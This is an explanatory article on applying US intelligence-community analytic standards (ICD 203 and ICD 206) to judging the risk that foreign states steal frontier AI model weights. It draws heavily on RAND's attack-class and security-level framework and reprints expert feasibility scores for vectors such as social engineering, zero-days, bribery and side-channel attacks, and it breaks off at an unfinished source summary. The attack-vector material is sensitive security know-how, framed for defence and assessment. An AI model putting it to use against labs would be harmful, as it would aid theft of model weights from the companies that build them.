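# Intelligence-community analytic standards applied to AI security threat assessment

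## What the standards require and which judgments about AI labs they would cover

The US intelligence community is the group of government agencies, including the CIA, that collect and analyse intelligence for the president, Congress and the armed forces. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates them. Since 2007, the DNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, has set common rules for how they write their assessments. It covers how analysts should describe sources, state probabilities, separate evidence from assumptions and deal with rival explanations.

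These rules apply to any subject, including the theft of advanced AI models from the companies that build them. A typical question is whether a state's hackers and spies will copy a given lab's best model within the next twelve months, using an operation of the size they ordinarily run. Intelligence agencies, research institutes and the labs themselves all make such judgments, but only the agencies have to follow ICD 203.

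### From the Iraq estimate to ICD 203

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a device by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and probably held up to 500 metric tons of them. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agent and no substantial chemical stocks. The pre-war assessments "were all wrong", in the words of *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter in the report of the commission that President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure.

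The commission faulted analysts for letting a hypothesis that was reasonable, given Saddam Hussein's record, become a presumption, so that they required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Nearly all the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defense Department officials had not vetted him, and CIA analysts relied on him because his stories matched what they already believed. Doubts about him never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from his speech to the United Nations.

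Iraq had also been buying high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, because they could serve that purpose and Iraq was good at hiding nuclear work. Yet the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Worst of all for its readers, the estimate did not disclose how thin the evidence was. The commission found no sign that political pressure had shaped the judgments, and blamed the failure on scarce intelligence and poor method.

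The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar verdict in July 2004, finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reporting (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). That December, before the presidential commission had finished, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but three of its sections concern the quality of analysis. One requires the DNI to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and sound in method. Another provides for "red-team" analysis, in which analysts challenge an assessment's conclusions. A third lets analysts take complaints about bias or political pressure to a designated official.

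ICD 203 turned those provisions into working rules. DNI Mike McConnell issued the first version on 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* noted at the time. James Clapper, a later DNI, replaced it on 2 January 2015 with the text still in force, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the DNI (ODNI). Two technical amendments have followed. The first made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints, independent. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as first signed had given that job to the head of the office's own standards group. The second requires agency heads to train their analysts in the standards every year. Neither amendment changed the standards themselves, and the published text shows no rewrite in 2025 or 2026.

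Congress changed the law related to the directive in December 2025. It added a yearly survey of intelligence staff on analytic objectivity and dropped the yearly briefings it had received on reviews of finished analysis, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004). A separate statutory requirement for annual training in ICD 203 expires in December 2027.

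Turnover at ODNI may matter more than any of this, because the rules depend on that office for review and enforcement. In June 2026 the acting director removed roughly 50 staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reported that critics accuse President Trump of dismantling much of what the government built after 2001. In November the CIA was reluctant to lend people to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, according to *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (Intelligence Online, 2026). It is too early to know how this has affected the analysis.

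### The five standards, the nine standards and who must follow them

ODNI sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, which includes analysts being aware of their own assumptions. It must be independent of political considerations. It must be timely enough for its readers to act on. It must draw on all available sources of intelligence. Finally, it must meet the nine tradecraft standards, which contain most of the practical detail. Under these an analyst must:

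1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment.
2. Explain the uncertainty in each major judgment, covering both how probable the event is and how good the basis for the judgment is.
3. Separate what the intelligence reports from what the analyst assumes or concludes.
4. Identify and assess plausible alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address matters that the reader has to deal with, and spell out the implications.
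6. Put the main message first and support it with clear, consistent reasoning, without leaving out contrary evidence.
7. State whether a judgment has changed since the last assessment, and why.
8. Make the most accurate judgment that the information allows, without dodging a hard call for fear of being wrong.
9. Use tables, maps or charts where they convey the point better than text.

The first four standards closely follow a list in the 2004 Act of things that reviewers should check, and they appear to respond to the intelligence failures on Iraq. Proper source descriptions would have exposed Curveball, and analysts who seriously examined alternatives would have considered the rocket explanation. ODNI adds that alternatives matter most when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have severe effects. The theft of a leading AI model plausibly meets both conditions.

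ICD 203 applies to the agencies of the intelligence community and to any other government body designated as part of the community, either by the president or jointly by the DNI and the head of the department concerned. It does not cover purely law enforcement information. If the FBI investigates an engineer for taking files from an AI company, the directive does not cover the criminal case material, but it does cover any intelligence about a foreign service behind the engineer. AI companies, think tanks and contractors writing on their own behalf do not have to follow the directive. They can adopt its rules voluntarily, but ODNI's reviewers examine only the agencies' work.

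### Model weights and the people who judge the threat to them

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The standard study of weight theft, by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), focused on weights because they embody everything that went into training: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights does not have to repeat the training. The thief only has to pay to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and know its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's usage restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

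The size of the weights file helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a document, but research ideas are much easier to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compared the two kinds of loss. Stolen weights give a state a working model at once, with no further research. A stolen training method can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

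States have an obvious motive to spy on AI labs because they can close a technological gap without paying for the work or waiting for it. Former officials made this case to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum technology.

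Four groups now assess this threat. The intelligence agencies do so under ICD 203, and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) includes a section on AI. RAND published the two studies above. The labs write their own threat models, partly from information they cannot safely share. Outside security firms such as Irregular also contribute. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* states that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 RAND study.

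These groups overlap a good deal. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. RAND also cited the agencies' annual threat assessment as evidence. Agreement between a lab's threat model and RAND's study is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people may have contributed to both. The Iraq commission described a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports from a single source gave the impression of mounting evidence.

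### RAND's classes of attack and defence

The claim "A state could steal the weights" is too vague to assess because states run both small and enormous operations. RAND therefore sorts operations, rather than actors, into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them unchanged from the 2024 study.

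| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with fewer resources and significant access |
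| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

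The strongest states run OC4 operations routinely and can carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A more exact version of the example question is whether an OC4 operation will copy the full weights of a given lab's best model within twelve months.

RAND pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defence needed to stop it:

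- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state institutions.
- SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND's wording gets more cautious at the higher security levels, and it includes no numbers. ICD 203 ties "likely" to a fixed range of probabilities, but RAND is not bound by that definition, so a reader cannot work out from an SL4 rating the odds that a lab would survive an attack. A lab that fully meets SL4 is still only protected against *most* OC4 operations, and it may face more than one.

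### Capability, intent and past action

Assessments of the threat to AI labs often conflate what an attacker could do, what it intends to do and what it has already done, though each needs its own evidence. An analyst judges capability from the attacker's skills and resources and the lab's defences, and intent from a state's priorities, its orders to its services and the other routes open to it. One such route is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, which copies abilities without copying weights. Evidence of past action comes from network logs, court cases and the behaviour of models that appear elsewhere.

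The Iraq estimate shows the damage from mixing them. Analysts had too little evidence of what the tubes were for, and relied instead on the fact that they could have gone into centrifuges. They also relied on Iraq's record of hiding weapons programmes in place of evidence about what it was doing at the time. RAND's study has a milder form of the same problem, because its feasibility scores for each method of attack combine the attacker's ability with its willingness to go ahead.

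As an invented example, suppose that an OC4 operation against the lab would succeed four times in five, and that there is a one in four chance that a state mounts one this year. If the state makes at most one attempt, the probability of theft this year is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent. An analyst who considered only capability would report 80 per cent, which is why intent should be estimated separately.

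Past action is the hardest of the three to establish. RAND warns that known attacks are only some of the real ones, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of public reports of an attack is therefore weak evidence that a lab's weights are safe. But it would be just as wrong to treat that absence as a sign of skilful concealment, which is how analysts came to dismiss Iraq's explanation of the tubes. Analysts should expect no public reports whether nobody has stolen the weights or a capable service has stolen them quietly, so the absence of reports does little to show which is true.

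The July 2026 hearing illustrates the distinction. Cilluffo's remark about the Ministry of State Security concerns intent. The thefts of military aircraft data that US officials attribute to China are past actions against other targets. The White House and American companies also accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which would be a past action against AI labs, but by a method other than copying the weights. This evidence makes an attempt to steal the weights more plausible, but it does not show that a state has already copied them or that an OC4 operation could get past a particular lab's defences.

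## Framing a question about an attacker's capability

ODNI's *ICD 203* governs how agencies produce and evaluate analysis, so a judgment has to be clear enough for someone to check later. "Foreign hackers pose a serious threat to the lab's weights" is too vague to check, because no event would show it to be wrong. Before making an estimate, an analyst has to specify the attacker, the target and how well the lab defends it, what counts as success, the period the judgment covers, and whether the probability applies to one attempt or to all attempts together.

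### The running example in full

Suppose that the target is Lab A, an invented company. The example question then becomes:

> If Lab A meets SL3 on 1 January 2027, what is the probability that at least one OC4 operation by a foreign state will copy the full weights of Lab A's most capable model during 2027?

| Element | Choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An OC4 operation by or for a foreign state | Criminals, insiders acting alone, OC5 operations, Lab A's own government |
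| Target and defences | The best model Lab A has trained at the time of the theft, wherever a copy sits; SL3 at the start of the year | Older models, other labs |
| Success | The state holds a complete copy of the weights | Partial copies, stolen research, distillation |
| Period | The copying finishes in 2027 | Break-ins that yield the weights only later |
| Attempts | Overall: at least one operation succeeds, allowing for the chance that no state tries | The success rate of a single attempt |

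The $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation excludes what a state has already invested in tools and infrastructure. RAND (2024) gives the example of a tool that exploits a flaw in the Chrome browser, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the tool can reuse it for far less, so an analyst who adds up market prices may put the operation in too high a class.

After a theft, investigators may also struggle to tell whether it was OC4 or OC5, since the classes are points on a continuum. Someone who only wants to know whether any state will get the weights should leave the class out of the question. The example includes the class because each security level is defined by the class of attack it should stop.

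RAND considers five settings in which copies of the weights exist: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service, and machines on which another organisation runs the model. The question covers all five, so a theft from a customer's data centre counts.

Defining success takes the most care. RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. If Lab A's weights leaked like that, every interested state could download them, but the answer to the question would still be no unless an OC4 operation had caused the leak. If the reader cares about who ends up with the weights, the analyst should ask a broader question.

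Even a precise question may not get a prompt answer. According to RAND, most groups that carry out advanced attacks go undiscovered for years, so a theft in 2027 might still be unknown outside the responsible state in January 2028.

### Scoring 38 methods of attack

RAND's study of weight theft is a good example because it includes definitions as well as scores. The researchers began by listing attack vectors, which are distinct methods that help an attacker reach or copy the weights. They drew candidates from the literature and their 32 interviews, then looked for evidence that each had worked in a real attack. A vector without public evidence could qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several reported real cases that remained secret. The final list had 38 vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to armed break-ins.

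The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. RAND gave them a scale and definitions, collected first estimates, showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. The experts could then argue in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

Some experts gave numbers, while others gave ranges or only verbal comments. RAND could not average such answers, so it describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

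This procedure has some weak points. Seeing a tentative score can pull experts' later answers towards it. An expert who skips a row may agree with the score or may not know. RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method when several cases were on record. That is sensible, but it probably corrects mainly scores that are too low, because a recorded success shows that an attack is possible, while it is hard to think of an observation that would show a score is too high.

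A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 for 20 to 40, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for more than 80 per cent. Five of the 38 rows show the pattern:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not know about) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
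| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from stray signals, such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the full OC4 column, nine vectors score 5 and another nine score 4. Only military takeover scores 1. These scores don't measure how likely a standard state operation against Lab A is to succeed, though a hurried reader could take them to mean that success is almost certain.

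### What the scores measure

The target in RAND's definition is an average technology company at SL1, with only widely available security such as multi-factor login, basic staff training and internal reviews. At SL3, Lab A would also have software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats, and regular attack exercises by an elite outside team. The 5 for social engineering therefore does not apply to Lab A, and the table has no column for better-defended targets.

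The one exception is that where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, the experts had to assume the target has it. They assumed secure hardware for the row on penetrating secure hardware, and presumably an air gap for the row on air-gapped networks. Different rows can therefore describe different targets, so ranking methods by their scores is risky.

An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remain. A flaw that only lets the attacker run code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not count.

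Suppose that a theft from Lab A takes three steps. The attackers have a 90 per cent chance of entering the network. Once inside, they have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the server that holds the weights, and once there, a 50 per cent chance of getting the file out. The chance of completing this route is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 per cent, although the first step alone would be rated 5. Other routes would raise the total chance of theft.

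Multiplying RAND's scores in the same way would count earlier steps twice, because each score already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks that the method depends on. The calculation for Lab A requires the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous ones have, which the experts did not estimate.

The scores include an attacker's willingness to use a particular method, given its cost and risk, which is narrower than intent. They leave out the chance that a state targets the lab in the first place, because RAND assumes the attacker is already trying to steal the weights. Unwillingness is presumably why military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, since the strongest states have armies that could seize an office building.

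RAND also describes the attacker in two incompatible ways. A note to the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class, but according to the accompanying explanation, the scores represent whichever actor in the class is best at the method. The difference is largest for OC3, which combines criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees. An employee may be well placed to copy files but very poor at finding zero-days. The difference also matters for OC4, because a method that only a few intelligence services have mastered would score low for an arbitrary actor and high for the best one.

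Finally, each score applies to one operation, however long it lasts, rather than to a calendar period, so the scores do not indicate how many operations will start in 2027. They also describe what was feasible in 2024. The scores for social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors are the least reliable now, because RAND marked those vectors as liable to change very rapidly.

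This matters less for RAND's own purpose, sorting defences into security levels, because that only requires the experts to tell a 1 from any higher score. A defence against a given vector generally belongs at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Placing a spy among a lab's job applicants, for example, scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so by this rule defences against it belong at SL4.

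RAND's label for a vector with a score of 1, "likely infeasible", can mislead, because the score covers chances of success up to one in five. A lab that took the label literally might ignore a method that works in one operation out of six.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords. Their views varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and unusual ways into networks. Side-channel attacks and bulk access to zero-days were especially contentious. Most agreed that nobody really knew the answers for the AI-specific vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

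This complicates the question about Lab A, which depends on the OC4 column. Side-channel attacks score 2 there. Every expert might have put the chance near 30 per cent, or they might have disagreed, with half saying 5 per cent and half saying 55, perhaps because they had access to different secrets. A reader cannot tell which, because the table gives neither the spread of opinion nor the number of experts behind each score.

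RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, because states have sometimes used new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them. But many of the scores are probably too high for a lab with better defences than SL1. Nobody has measured either error, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

An analyst working on Lab A can still use the table, mainly as a checklist. The analyst can go through the 38 vectors, set aside those that Lab A's defences have closed off, and ask experts about the rest, specifying SL3 and full theft in the question. RAND similarly suggests that organisations use the scores for rough calibration while building threat models from their own private information.

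### The 2026 follow-up on research ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same framework to research ideas, which they call algorithmic insights. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten participants in person and ten contributing separately, and published the results in July 2026. They list 44 attack vectors and count 38 as inherited from the earlier study and six as new. The new ones include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out in casual conversation.

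The newer list leaves out some of the 2024 entries, including password cracking and distillation. The 2024 experts also disagreed about human spying, while the 2026 participants consistently treated it as the most serious threat to research ideas.

The report gives two conflicting accounts of how the experts rated the vectors. In the methods chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. In the next chapter, they write that the experts rated each vector from 1 to 5, following the 2024 method. If the first account is right, the new scores mean something quite different from the 2024 scores.

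Suppose 20 experts vote on whether an attack is "feasible", and all of them think it has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they take "feasible" to mean that the attack *could* work, all 20 vote yes and it gets the top score. If they take it to mean that the attack would *probably* work, all 20 vote no and it gets the bottom score, even though their estimate is the same.

A split vote is also hard to interpret. The share of yes votes measures how many experts agree that the attack is above some threshold, so it matches the probability of success only by coincidence. Ten yes votes out of 20 would put the attack in the middle of the scale, which a reader of the 2024 study would take to mean 40 to 60 per cent. The vote could split the same way if half of the experts thought the attack nearly certain to work and the other half thought it hopeless.

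In a panel of 20, one vote moves the share by five percentage points, so the choice of experts matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants from the intelligence world mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the cost. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might well have produced different scores.

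Readers cannot check any of this against the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer them to Appendix D for the full scores, but Appendix D is about compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. The table of contents lists no score table, and the report's page on the RAND website mentions no separate file. The scores appear to be unpublished, perhaps because of an editing error.

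The gap makes changes in scores hard to interpret. In 2024, software supply-chain attacks, which go through outside code that a company builds into its own software, scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for opportunistic professionals. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported high scores for these attacks for every class, including amateurs. The attacks may have become easier, or research ideas may be more exposed to them because so many people have those ideas on their computers. The change could also come from counting yes votes. A panel on Lab A could avoid this confusion by asking each expert for a percentage and publishing the range of answers for every step.

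## Grading and describing the sources

An analyst studying Lab A depends mostly on what other people report, and those people may be mistaken or have something to gain. The first tradecraft standard in ICD 203 therefore requires analysts to describe the sources behind a judgment, and a companion ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains how. It replaced a 2007 version and applies to the types of assessment that the agencies designate.

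### Describing the sources

Under ICD 206, analysts add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. They should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. If a newspaper summarises a security firm's report, analysts should cite the report itself.

An endnote helps readers find a source but not decide whether to believe it. For that, analysts write a *source descriptor*, a brief account of whatever affects the source's credibility. ODNI gives a long list of factors, including expertise, completeness and whether anyone has validated the source. Four of the others matter especially for Lab A:

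- Access: did the source see the intrusion, or hear about it from someone else?
- Motive: what does the source gain if people believe the story?
- Age: when was the information true? A description of Lab A's network from March may be useless by December.
- Possible deception: could the attacker, or a rival of the attacker, have planted the evidence?

Readers learn almost nothing from the descriptor "a reliable industry source". A better one would be "a former Lab A engineer who left in March 2026, worked on the training cluster but never saw the security team's logs, and is suing the company".

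When analysts cite an intelligence report, they use its original source descriptor and must explain any substantial change. This should keep warnings about a source from being dropped, as the doubts about Curveball were. For public sources, analysts can write their own descriptors. If a source such as a web page or phone call may disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

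A *source summary statement* should give the overall strengths and weaknesses of the sources, identify those that matter most to the main judgments, and point out where sources support or contradict each other. ODNI "strongly encourages" these statements but doesn't require them. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), the record of an ODNI-sponsored conference, reports that people in the agencies disagree about whether to include the statements at all, and fear that the standards have become a box-ticking exercise. But the experts at the conference thought the ideas behind ICD 203 would work in private companies.

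Much of the evidence about AI labs is public, but ICD 206 has no instructions for citing social media posts or data that a commercial provider has repackaged. Pangea Research explains that a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, provides those instructions.

Labs see little of this work because the agencies remove the sourcing from an assessment before releasing it to the public. A lab whose staff have security clearances may learn more about the sources from a version classified at a lower level, which should normally keep some of the sourcing.

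### Separating reports, assumptions and judgments

The third tradecraft standard separates reported information from assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Judgments are conclusions drawn from the intelligence, the analysis and the assumptions.

Suppose an analyst writes, "A foreign intelligence service broke into one of Lab A's suppliers to prepare the theft of its weights." That sentence mixes all three:

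- Reported: a security firm found that an intruder had entered the supplier's network with a stolen password and opened plans of Lab A's data centre.
- Assumed: the firm is right that the intruder works for the foreign service. It based this on the intruder's tools.
- Judged: the service is preparing to steal the weights.

If criminals also use the same tools, the case against the foreign service no longer holds, even though the break-in still happened. ICD 203 requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong.

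The firm's identification of the intruder was a judgment. An analyst who copies it without the reasoning behind it presents it as fact, and the next person to repeat it may not know that anyone doubted it.

### The Admiralty code

Many military and intelligence organisations grade their reports with a letter and a number. The British Admiralty developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

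| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: reliable without exception | 1: other sources confirm it |
| B: reliable most of the time | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: often unreliable | 4: open to doubt |
| E: not to be relied on | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging | 6: no basis for judging |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before. The number rates how probable the information is, given everything else the analyst knows. An excellent source can pass on an implausible story (A5), and a known liar can report something that others have confirmed (E1). F and 6 only mean that nobody can judge the source or the information yet, so they are not the worst grades. A Lab A employee who has never spoken to an investigator before would get an F.

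The code does not record motive, age or possible deception. Its top credibility grade also differs in kind from the others. Confirmation is a reason to believe a report rather than a degree of probability, and sources that confirm each other can all be wrong.

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a field exercise in which US Army researchers found that fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had matching source and information grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. Some matching is natural, since good sources are usually right, but the high share of B2s suggests that officers were using that grade as a default. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official answer about one time in seven on the source and about half the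 time on the information. A flow chart meant to guide them made no difference.

Samet then studied how 37 Army captains read the grades. They were finishing an intelligence course, and 21 of them had used the code before. The captains did the same exercises twice, two weeks apart.

In one exercise, the captains saw one grade and estimated the chances of each possible value for the other. Ten answered as if the first grade gave no information about the second, and the other 27 expected the two to match. Samet counted only the ten as following the Army manual, which told officers to judge the source and the report independently. That seems too strict, because officers can make two separate judgments and still find that reliable sources tend to send true reports. It is more worrying that 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently. If an officer gives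 a report a 2 only because the source is a B, a reader who takes B2 as two separate points in the report's favour is counting the source's reliability twice.

The captains were also asked how likely a report from a "fairly reliable" source was to be true. Their answers ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, as did their answers for "possibly true" information. They agreed much more on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations of A to E and 1 to 5 by each captain's estimates, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89. Each captain was also fairly consistent from one session to the next. Two people can therefore both use the code sensibly without noticing that they mean different things by it.

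A one-step drop in credibility (the number scale) lowered the captains' estimates by about 15 percentage points on average, about twice the 7-point effect of a one-step drop in reliability (the letter scale).

Real users may well be less consistent than this. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, because their answers were incoherent. The captains were also interpreting grades they had been told were correct, which is easier than assigning grades.

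Samet suggested replacing the code with a single probability that the report is true, given the source's record. For Lab A, that probability plus a written descriptor would probably work better than a letter and a digit. The probability shows how much the analyst believes the report, and the descriptor gives the reasons.

### The sources available on AI labs

Security firms that investigate break-ins often have the best technical evidence, such as malicious software and records of what an intruder did, but they also sell protection. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, describes the firms' free public reports mainly as marketing for their paid services, which include fuller private reports. The public reports are therefore likely to favour dramatic cases and sometimes to exaggerate them.

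A lab knows its own network better than any outsider does, but its interests can bias its statements in either direction. It may play down a break-in to reassure customers and investors, or play up foreign spying when it wants government help or restrictions on a competitor. It may also not know what happened. If its logs are incomplete, a lab could truthfully say "We found no evidence that anyone copied the weights" even though someone had.

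Unnamed officials may have seen secret intelligence, but the reader cannot check their access or their track record. "A person familiar with the matter" could be someone who ran the investigation or someone who read a summary of it. Officials who talk to reporters often want to build support for a policy or a budget, so they tend to pass on intelligence that helps their case.

Leakers choose which documents to release and may change them. This can mislead readers who trust leaked documents more because their writers did not expect the public to read them. In the case researchers call Tainted Leaks, hackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and the published documents mixed false material with genuine material. Maschmeyer and colleagues note that the evidence pointed to a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Someone who wanted to discredit Lab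 A could do the same with its internal security reviews.

Expert opinion can draw on many cases, including some that will never become public. But experts tend to generalise from the cases they have worked on, and former intelligence officers may have spent their careers on unusually capable attackers. Consultants gain business when companies are worried. Some also work for the labs, as many of RAND's interviewees did.

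### Why the known attacks are a skewed sample

An attack becomes public only if someone discovers it and someone decides to report it. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, compares the missing attacks to uncounted war casualties. Researchers usually ignore the missing attacks or assume they resemble the known ones.

Clumsy attackers are more likely to be discovered than skilled ones. *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (Farrell, 2013) cites a remark by one of the people behind Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, that the most elegant attacks work best when the victim never learns of the theft.

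Maschmeyer and colleagues identified three features that make a security firm more likely to publish a case: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They drew these from public statements, earlier research and an interview with a threat researcher. They then collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres.

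They expected the firms to neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely pay for expensive protection. Only 82 of the firms' 629 reports (13 per cent) discussed such attacks, and only 22 made them the main subject. One firm found that activists, journalists and non-profit organisations made up 36 per cent of the targets in one campaign by the Russian group APT28, yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society.

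The firms also attributed 88 per cent of the attacks on civil society to China, Russia or Iran, while the independent centres attributed more attacks to other governments than to those three. The centres have their own bias, since they look for attacks on civil society, and the paper does not treat their reports as a representative sample. The comparison still shows that the firms were missing, or choosing not to publish, a good deal of activity, but it cannot prove that commercial motives were the reason.

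None of these data concern AI labs, which are rich and famous. By the same three criteria, firms should be keen to publish a report on an attack on a lab by Chinese intelligence using a new technique, and less keen to publish one on an attack by a little-known government using a stolen password. But a lab that hires a firm to investigate may insist on secrecy, so the firm may be unable to publish the cases it knows best.

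To see how discovery and publication interact, suppose that states carry out 100 operations against AI labs, 80 with stolen passwords and 20 with zero-days.

| | Stolen passwords | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 80 | 20 |
| Discovered | 40 | 5 |
| Published | 4 | 4 |

Zero-days account for a fifth of the operations but half of the published cases, even though investigators are worse at discovering them. A lab that planned its defences around the published cases would spend too much on zero-days and too little on passwords. Different rates of discovery and publication could reverse the error, and nobody knows the real rates. An analyst should therefore use public cases to learn which attacks are possible, but be very cautious about using them to estimate how common each kind is.

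### A source summary statement for Lab A

Suppose that the analyst has four invented sources on whether a foreign state will try to steal Lab A's weights in 2027:

| Source | Content | Access | Motive and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm's report, November 2026 | The break-in at the supplier; the firm concludes that a foreign service is preparing to steal the weights | Examined the supplier's computers | Sells protection to AI companies; withheld most of its data |
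| Newspaper article, early December | An unnamed official says that the service is preparing to steal the weights | Unknown | May want support for new security rules |
| Think-tank paper, mid-December | A former official makes the same claim | Left government in 2024 | Advises security companies |
| Lab A's statement, late December | Lab A has found no sign that anyone reached the weights | Its own logs | Wants to reassure customers; a skilled intruder could have avoided the logs |

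The source summary statement might read:

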